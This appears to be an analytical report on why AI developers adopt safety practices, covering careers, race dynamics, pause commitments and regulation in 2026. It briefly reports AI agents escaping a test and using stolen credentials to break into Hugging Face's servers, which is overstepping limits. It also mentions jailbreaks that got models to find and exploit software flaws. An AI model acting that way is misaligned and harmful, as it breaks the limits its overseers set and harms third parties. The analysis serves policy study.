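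The political scientist Stephen Rosen thought that whether an innovation lasts depends on the careers of the people who practice it. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argued that a peacetime military changes when respected senior officers support a new way of fighting and create a path to high rank for younger officers who practice it. Outsiders and mavericks rarely succeed because they can't promote anyone.

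His account of the aircraft carrier differs from Horowitz's. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the US Navy's aviation bureau from 1921, worked to make flying a route to senior command. A 1926 law then reserved carrier command for aviators. An ambitious young officer could learn to fly without giving up hope of becoming an admiral. In Britain, the new Royal Air Force controlled naval aircraft for most of the interwar period, so the Royal Navy had few senior officers who had made their careers in aviation.

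Age predicts little about which AI developers adopt safety practices, which fits Rosen's argument that an old organization can adopt an innovation if its leaders create a path to promotion for the people working on it. He would expect safety practices to last where safety researchers move into senior jobs with a say over releases. If only product work leads to those jobs, the most ambitious researchers will move to products, and even a large safety team will lose arguments.

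Developers don't publish promotion or turnover rates for their safety staff, so the only available test is a handful of public events.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On September 12, according to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like employees have.

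By October 1, OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it does not say what they were.

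The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and replies that "talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

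Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior leaders supported the work. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking to *The Information*, which published an article on September 1 about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

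Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has given no details and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Both sides agree that the dispute is about handling information, but they disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and the company was still writing its policies during it. Whether such rules are clear matters beyond the three cases, because working with outside testers largely means giving them sensitive information. If employees don't know how much they may share, the cautious choice is to share very little.

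The dismissals fit Rosen's account only partly. A navy can punish an aviator for breaking rules without closing the path for other aviators, and OpenAI still has senior managers in charge of safety research. But if Balesni is right that executives supported his work, their support did not protect him. Better evidence would be whether OpenAI gives METR the access Altman promised and promotes the next person to do Korbak's job. The three write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If they are right, OpenAI's safety practices could weaken even if its written framework stays the same.

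Safety staff at OpenAI had already found other ways to exert influence. Wang coined the term "pacing", which became the theme of Pacing the Frontier, a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees. That is a large number, but they probably petitioned because they lacked the authority to slow development themselves.

### A resignation at Anthropic

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He thought it was too weak because researchers who see the dangers carry on for fear that a competitor will move faster.

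Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his resignation is weak evidence about the careers of safety researchers. In Rosen's terms, he was closer to a battleship officer than to an aviator. His resignation does show that worry about the dangers reached beyond the safety teams, which should make it easier to win support for safety practices.

A public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), is more directly relevant to the theory. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superhuman AI. Fortune reported that two current employees also publicly agreed with Coxon. News reports from that week mention no penalty for any of them.

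That suggests safety researchers at Anthropic can speak freely and that at least one of them holds a senior position. But Rosen also had in mind the kind of authority Moffett's aviators gained when they rose to command ships, and Hubinger's post did not show that he could delay a model.

These events also can't be compared with anything at the lowest-scoring developers. A developer with little or no safety team has few safety researchers to fire or lose, so public disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic may partly be a sign that they have adopted more safety practices. The press also watches these two companies much more closely than it watches DeepSeek or Mistral.

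### Who can overrule safety staff

Written policies give some idea of who has authority. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's findings with what is known about Anthropic's 2025 policy.

| Developer | Authority over releases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided jointly under the 2025 policy. |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can override. |
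| Google DeepMind | It is unclear whether any internal body can stop a release without the executives' agreement. |
| Meta | The framework gives the board no power over decisions to release a model. |
| xAI | The framework names no one who decides and no body that advises or audits. |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | None has published a framework that would answer the question. |

Some of these companies also let other employees see what the safety staff found, which makes it harder to overrule the safety staff quietly. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with many employees. OpenAI's employees can read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, subject to confidentiality. But OpenAI has no written duty to tell any outside body if tests show that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk.

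Meta's framework sends reports of violations to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, among others, and protects employees who report in good faith. If the director can delay a release, the post is the kind of senior job Rosen would look for. The reviewers also criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

The companies appear in nearly the same order in this table as in the index, but this only weakly supports Rosen, because the reviewers considered decision authority when they graded the frameworks. The similarity among the leaders is more informative. No developer is known to let its safety staff stop a release on their own, so formal authority can't explain why OpenAI tests its models so much more thoroughly than xAI does.

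## Are laggards unable or unwilling to adopt?

OpenAI may test its models more thoroughly than xAI because it has more people who know how, or because it expects to gain more from testing. Any laggard, a developer that adopts a practice late or not at all, may similarly be unable or unwilling to adopt it. Training and ready-made tests would help a developer that is unable, but would do little for an unwilling one. Outsiders can easily confuse the two, as Gilli and Gilli thought Horowitz had done with terrorist groups.

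### The case for each explanation

One reason to think laggards are unable to adopt safety practices is that these practices are hard even for the leading developers. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer with few specialists could run the same quick tests but might find the results even harder to interpret.

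A safety practice also requires routines for testing each model before launch, deciding what the result means and having a safeguard ready if the result is bad. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023 and switched on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025. Its earlier models had not required them, so it had 20 months to prepare. A laggard whose models catch up quickly may have much less time to prepare.

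One reason to think laggards are unwilling is that help is easy to find. Any developer can read the leaders' policies, hire people who have worked under them, and invite outside testers, some of whom charge nothing. A company that can train a competitive model can presumably learn to test one. If it still doesn't adopt a safety practice, it has probably decided that the practice isn't worth the trouble. It may not believe the danger is real, or it may accept the danger but expect to lose customers if it delays a model and its rivals don't.

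### When adoption pays

A simple condition, which comes from no published study, separates these reasons. A developer that is able to adopt a practice will do so when

*s* × *H* + *R* + *P* > *C* + *D*.

The terms, all in money over the same period, are:

- *H* is the harm to everyone that the practice would prevent, as the developer estimates it.
- *s* is the share of that harm that would fall on the developer itself, for example through damage to its own systems.
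- *R* is the value of a better reputation with customers, recruits and investors.
- *P* is the penalties the developer escapes by adopting, weighted by how likely they are.
- *C* is the direct cost of staff, computing and testers.
- *D* is the cost of delay, meaning the sales and the technical lead that the developer loses while its model waits.

Suppose a practice would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and the disaster would cost the world $10 billion. The practice then prevents an expected $100 million of harm a year. If the developer would bear a tenth of the damage, its share of that benefit is $10 million a year. The table adds the other terms, in millions of dollars. All the numbers are invented.

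| Case | *s* × *H* | *R* | *P* | *C* | *D* | Does it adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 30 | No (25 < 42) |
| A subsidy covers the direct cost | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 30 | No (25 < 30) |
| It risks a penalty | 10 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 30 | Yes (45 > 42) |
| It risks a penalty but doubts the danger | 1 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 30 | No (36 < 42) |
| Its rivals delay their models too | 10 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 5 | Yes (25 > 17) |

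Without any intervention, the developer would spend $42 million to gain $25 million, so it doesn't adopt the practice, even though doing so would save the world $100 million. A subsidy reduces *C*, but in this example it fails even when it covers the whole direct cost, because the delay is more expensive than the work. A penalty acts on *P* instead. Avoiding a $100 million fine that has a 20% chance of being imposed is worth $20 million, which is just enough to make adoption worthwhile for the developer.

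The same fine isn't enough to bring about adoption if the developer's leaders think the practice would prevent only a tenth as much harm. If rivals also delay their models, the developer adopts the practice without any fine or subsidy.

If the developer has nobody who can carry out the practice, the penalty costs it an expected $20 million a year and makes nobody safer, while the subsidy pays for work it can't do. It could use the subsidy to hire and train people, but neither policy produces adoption until they are ready.

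The condition treats a company as one person doing a calculation, although safety staff and product managers may want different things. It also treats ability as fixed, but a developer that expects to gain nothing from a practice has no reason to hire anyone who could carry it out. A developer may therefore lack the staff for a practice because it was unwilling to adopt it earlier.

### How a race changes the risk a competitor accepts

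How much a developer loses by delaying depends on how close its rivals are and what they do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses game theory to model two states racing to be the first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. (Trager later joined the panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute.)

Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has some chance of moving up a level. It also chooses whether to wait or to use a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but the highest risk of a disaster that hurts both states. The version one level down is safer. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

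Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner of the race loses nothing and the loser loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity, so a disaster is always worse than defeat. The race can have several equilibria, or pairs of strategies that neither side would want to change on its own. Stafford and colleagues focus on the least dangerous one, so their results describe a best case.

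The payoffs explain why even evenly matched rivals may not wait. Suppose both are at level 2 and plan to hold off until the technology is safe. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose *e*/2. One of them then considers using the safer version now. Let *w* be the chance that this attempt ends the race, by victory or disaster, and *d* the chance that it causes a disaster. The attempt saves the state *e*/2 with probability *w*, but costs it 1 with probability *d*. Waiting is therefore stable only if

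*e* × *w* ≤ 2*d*.

If the attempt has a 50% chance of ending the race and a 5% chance of causing a disaster, both sides will wait only if *e* is 0.2 or less. Above 0.2, each would rather make the attempt than risk letting the other win.

The first of Stafford and colleagues' two main results is that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, with *e* at 0.3, one state is a level ahead of the other. If the most powerful version has a risk of disaster above about 20% per attempt, both states wait, and they use only the safer version if the laggard catches up. If research brings the risk below about 17%, both states always use the most powerful version they have. The race is then more likely to end in disaster, even though each attempt is safer. Further improvements do reduce the overall risk, because the states are already taking as many chances as they can.

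The second result is that a laggard catching up can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on its position. A laggard with little chance of winning, or little to lose from defeat, waits to use its technology. The race then becomes more dangerous if it catches up. But a laggard that would lose a lot from defeat, and whose technology is good enough to win, may use that technology before it knows how to do so safely. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance at lower risk. Higher enmity does not make the race safer in either case.

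The model fits AI developers only loosely. It has a single prize, whereas several companies can sell AI models at once, and a developer that is far behind usually sells its weaker model instead of waiting. But Stafford and colleagues get similar results both with more than two racers and when a disaster mainly hurts the racer that causes it. They also mention that technology companies face similar pressures.

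The model suggests that an AI developer can be both unable and unwilling to adopt safety practices. The dangerous laggard lacks the knowledge to deploy safely, but deploys anyway because it is afraid of losing. The model also suggests that believing in the danger won't necessarily make a developer careful. If its leaders think a less responsible rival would do terrible things with the technology, *e* is high for them, and they may accept more risk to win.

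### Evidence from the laggards

Lack of money can't explain the low scores of Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI in the Future of Life Institute's index, and lack of skill doesn't explain them well either. xAI could test its models for deception but had no rule for responding to the bad results. Writing such a rule takes no scientific skill, so unwillingness is the more likely explanation.

Alibaba Cloud also seems to have some of the people it needs for safety work. The institute says that both the team that builds its Qwen models and Alibaba's security team do such work, and that Alibaba Cloud is more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. It still has no safety framework. Meta improved its framework and testing within months, so any lack of ability there can't have been severe.

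It is harder to tell whether Z.ai, which has a small safety team, is unable or unwilling. The institute criticizes the company for "complete passivity" because it leaves the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. A small team might defer to the government because it lacks the capacity to do more, or because its managers see no reason to. The institute also uses the same wording about Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so the criticism is weak evidence about Z.ai in particular.

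Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. It also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". These objections reflect a disagreement about who should control AI and don't suggest that Mistral lacks the skill to test its models.

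The statement doesn't deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, so it doesn't confirm the reviewers' complaint that Mistral's leaders dismiss severe risks. But it leaves out the people who pose those risks. Although a bank that downloads a model has good reasons to add controls, someone who wants to build a weapon won't add any. Openness also gives Mistral no more reason to skip dangerous-capability evaluations than it gives Z.ai or DeepSeek.

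Leaders' statements about risk are weak evidence of how their companies will act. The institute found that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. A chief executive may talk about extinction and still refuse to delay a model. Demand from a large customer may also lead an executive who scoffs at that risk to approve a test.

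### The leaders' retreat from their promises to pause

The leading developers are a better test, because they have become more skilled since they first promised to pause. If they now promise less, it can't be because they have become less able.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most visibly. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, traces how the exceptions grew. The table compares four versions.

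| Version | When Anthropic would pause | How this depended on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures | It might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe. |
| May 2025 | If a model in training reached a level that required stricter security and the security wasn't ready | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. |
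| February 2026 | If it clearly led the field with a highly capable model, or if its safeguards were weaker than those of competitors that all had strong ones | The promise applied only in these two situations. |
| July 2026 | In the same situations, and it would "strongly consider pausing" in others | The firm promise still applied only in the same two situations. |

Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean a model that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed it up. The May 2025 version made a much more concrete promise. If temporary measures weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw a model from use or even delete its weights, though it thought this would rarely be necessary. That version's broader exception dates from October 2024, so the promise depended on competitors well before the 2026 rewrite.

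As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strict safeguards before the rewrite and could relax them if others were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite did not lower any safeguards already in place. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could copy at a similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so. Matching these safeguards would move it closer to the peer ceiling.

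OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would then have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

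The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. According to one reviewer, all the developers allow themselves to apply their rules less strictly if competitors don't have similar ones. Such summaries are weaker evidence than the text of the policies.

### Reasons for the retreat

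Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting its policy. Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had come to favor competitiveness over safety rules. Some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

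Only the point about safeguards is about ability, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Any developer can stop training a model. The promise applied when the safeguards weren't ready, so being unable to build them was a reason to pause.

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

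In the adoption condition, careless rivals increase *D* and reduce *H*, because a pause by one developer alone prevents little harm and could even cause some. This is unwillingness, though the motive could be concern for the public as much as for profit. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, because either motive would lead to the same policy. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the promise had not been tested when Anthropic withdrew it.

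Critics reply that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise. One critic, responding to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. One of the institute's reviewers thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every company.

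Williams and Freund were also critical at first but came to see the change more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They are right that an empty promise protects nobody, but they also acknowledge that releasing a model without adequate safeguards under the old policy would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly government action. Now that the promise is gone, going ahead would do less damage to Anthropic's reputation, which makes a pause less likely, even if it was never very likely.

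### OpenAI's pause and the calls for a joint one

OpenAI did pause part of its work in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company's framework required extra safeguards during the development of such a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a temporary slowdown that included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

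Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. The pause is good evidence that a leading developer will accept some delay even when its rivals carry on. But two weeks is a short delay, and OpenAI had unusual reasons to accept it. Its agents had just broken into Hugging Face's servers, so it had seen how a failure could hurt its own reputation. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, though it said the incident had underscored the urgency.

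The company was also changing its rules at the time. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached the critical level, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework after it found that Astra might have reached that level. A developer that revises a threshold just as its model reaches it may be correcting an outdated rule or avoiding an inconvenient one, and the wording of the new rule would help to show which.

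Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other. Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. The institute points out that these endorsements came with many conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

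Companies that mainly fear what they would lose by delaying would make this kind of offer, because they would lose much less if others paused too. But so would a company that never intends to pause and expects the conditions won't be met. We should be able to tell them apart by how hard they work to bring the conditions about. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push for stronger regulation, and that its efforts so far seem to fall short.

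### How to tell the difference at one developer

The most useful evidence about a developer like DeepSeek would be a failed attempt to adopt a safety practice. Unfilled job openings, or a biology test that staff began but couldn't interpret, would suggest that the developer was unable to adopt it, while a record of managers rejecting a proposal from qualified staff would suggest that it was unwilling. Outsiders rarely see such records, but former employees and auditors may.

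An outside group could also run an experiment by offering to test the developer's next model for free, without delaying the launch, and letting the developer decide whether to publish the results. That would remove most of the direct cost, the delay and the need for expertise. A developer that still refused would probably be unwilling. The offer would have to come from a group the developer trusts, since a Chinese company might have good reasons not to give an unreleased model to an American institute.

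Practices that need almost no expertise also help show whether a developer is unable or unwilling. Any developer, for example, can name the person who decides whether to release a model. A shortage of specialists is a weak explanation for adopting none of these practices. Inability is more plausible when a developer adopts all of them but runs no difficult tests.

Timing can also help show whether a developer was unable or unwilling, when its incentives change faster than its staff could. Z.ai could hardly have built a new safety organization in the two months before its hold on GLM-5.3, so it probably could have held back GLM-5.2 too but saw no reason to. But delaying a download is much easier than testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so Z.ai may well have been unwilling to stage its releases and unable to run that kind of test.

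## When do governments bring about adoption?

Z.ai could probably have staged the release of GLM-5.2 but saw no reason to. A developer in that position may change only when someone outside forces it to. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that armed forces also usually need outside pressure to change. Officers prefer the methods they have trained for, and in quiet times civilian leaders leave them alone. When a foreign threat alarms civilian leaders, they examine how the military plans to fight and may force it to change. They seldom have the technical knowledge to design the change themselves, so they look for dissenting officers, whom Posen calls mavericks, and back them against their superiors.

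Posen studied Britain, Germany and France between the world wars. Royal Air Force leaders favored bombers and gave fighter defense a low priority. British politicians feared German raids on London, and from late 1937 the government moved money toward fighters. Under Hugh Dowding, Fighter Command linked the fighters to a chain of radar stations, and the system held off the German air force in 1940. In Germany, Hitler backed Heinz Guderian, who wanted independent tank forces. By 1940, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, the German army could build its attack on France around ten armored divisions. French politicians mostly left the details of fighting to the army, which kept to slow, centrally controlled battles and lost in six weeks.

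France faced the same enemy as Britain but didn't make the same change, so a threat doesn't bring about change unless politicians step in. Rosen, who thought innovations last when officers can build careers on them, doubted that politicians matter that much. The Royal Air Force had worked on air defense since the First World War, and Dowding was not an outsider but a senior officer who had run its research. Rosen thought civilians seldom know enough to direct a change, but can speed up work that respected officers have already begun.

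Posen's theory predicts that governments will press AI developers after an alarming event, with help from insiders. Rosen's objection implies that officials can easily order a delay but will struggle to specify a good test. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) describes a similar problem in the US government's dealings with military AI companies. Officials need the companies' expertise, but the more tightly they control the companies, the less they benefit from it. Johansen and Kruck expect strict rules with sanctions when technology and rivalry between states are both moving fast, followed by dissatisfaction and another change of approach.

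### The Seoul pledges

The gentlest kind of pressure is a public promise with no penalty for breaking it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, METR had listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Mistral, Z.ai, IBM and Samsung were among the eight not listed.

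Nobody appears to have published a full count since. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, so the total then was between 12 and 18.

The pledge can account for at most nine of the twelve policies, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit, which is hard to explain except by the deadline. A promise with a deadline can evidently lead a company to adopt a practice if it was already close to doing so and has a reputation to protect.

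The promise was also an easy one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules and proposals, rates the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic as the lightest. CSIS thinks the companies probably helped negotiate the Seoul text in the weeks before the summit. Even so, many signatories missed the deadline.

### What California and the EU require

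California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and the EU's AI Act both give safety frameworks legal force. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how a developer can comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. The table mostly follows Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for developers' staff.

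| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations; the strictest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, unless they get a waiver |
| Start | January 2026 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
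| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories must write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Outside testing | Developers must disclose whether they used it | Signatories should use independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
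| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days, or about four weeks, with a model before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had allowed their outside testers two to three weeks at most. SB 53 has no such standard, but it covers models that the public never sees. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

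SB 53 and the Code also help Posen's mavericks. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish risk staff in California for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger. Signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate against staff who take such information to the authorities. Neither rule clearly covers a case like Tomek Korbak's at OpenAI, where the dispute was about what he told METR, a private evaluator.

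The EU's fines could persuade a developer to adopt a practice in some cases where SB 53's would not. In the invented example, the developer is $17 million a year short of finding a practice worthwhile. A single $1 million fine under SB 53 would be too small to change its decision, even if the fine were certain. But if the developer had revenue of $1 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $30 million, and a 60% chance of paying it would be an expected loss of $18 million, more than the shortfall. SB 53 could still work through embarrassment or fines for repeated violations. Fines alone are unlikely to make a large developer delay a model.

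### Frameworks before and after the deadlines

All five American-owned companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published a framework before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not bring about their first frameworks. xAI had not revised its framework by June 2026. Meta published a better version of its own in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect and four months before EU enforcement, so the timing doesn't show which rule, if any, prompted the revision.

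Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and narrowed its promise to pause. It gave other reasons for doing so, but SB 53 does give companies a reason to write weaker promises, even as it makes their existing ones more reliable. A developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework, and a promise to "strongly consider" a pause is much harder to break than a promise to pause. Nobody has rescored the 2026 frameworks against the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to see whether the wording has become weaker overall.

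The laws require little that the leading developers weren't already doing. CSIS found that the more demanding state bills failed, while those that resembled existing company practice passed. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS compared has that requirement. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York legislators also removed it from the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

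Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed a law that Hiscott and colleagues describe as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of AI developers. Even the leading developers had reported no independent review of their safety evaluations, so this law requires something new of them and will be a better test of whether legislation brings about adoption.

Enforcement of California's law, SB 53, is also being tested. After SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken the law by not publishing a transparency report with the model. If the state does nothing about a clear breach, other companies will learn that they can skip reports too.

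### Does 10^26 still catch the right developers?

Legislators chose training operations, the number of calculations used to train a model, as their measure because they are easier to measure than a model's dangers. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

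That probably doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because the law covers any developer that has begun training a model above the threshold. But the framework the law requires applies to the developer's "frontier models", which are defined by the same threshold. A highly capable Claude model could therefore fall outside the legal duties even though Anthropic is covered. Anthropic publishes reports on such models anyway, but a less willing developer might not.

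A fixed threshold also misses more capable models as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations at first would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, close to the EU's much lower threshold. Companies that spend ever more on computing would still cross 10^26 with their largest models, so the law would continue to cover the richest developers but miss some capable ones that spend less and are more likely to lag in adopting safety practices.

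The EU can partly correct for this by designating smaller models that pose a systemic risk, as CSIS notes. The US government has tried defining which models it covers by their abilities. According to the Center for American Progress, its voluntary testing framework covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition stays current as methods improve, but a developer may not know whether a model qualifies until it has trained and tested the model.

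### The US restrictions of June 2026

Direct orders are the strongest form of pressure, and the US government began using them in 2026, much as Posen would predict. The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation the previous year. But after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the model's hacking ability led the White House to briefly consider requiring developers to submit models for review.

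The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 was milder. It asked developers to share new models with the government 30 days before general release, and Lawfare reports that a draft had asked for 90. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) points out that the order required no license or advance clearance.

Ten days later, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to restrict access to two models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and in one case to write code exploiting a flaw. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce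 Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The government then restored access to the models in stages. On June 26 it approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fortune (2026) noted that this arrangement resembled Anthropic's restricted launch in the spring. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

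OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On June 26, it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would limit initial access to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. It complied with the government's request but argued that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders.

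These restrictions worked much faster than any pledge or law. Within a month, two of the most valuable AI companies had limited their flagship models because officials told them to. The delay also left time for testing. Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking within hours, and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. OpenAI might have done so without the government's request, since the institute was testing the model before release anyway.

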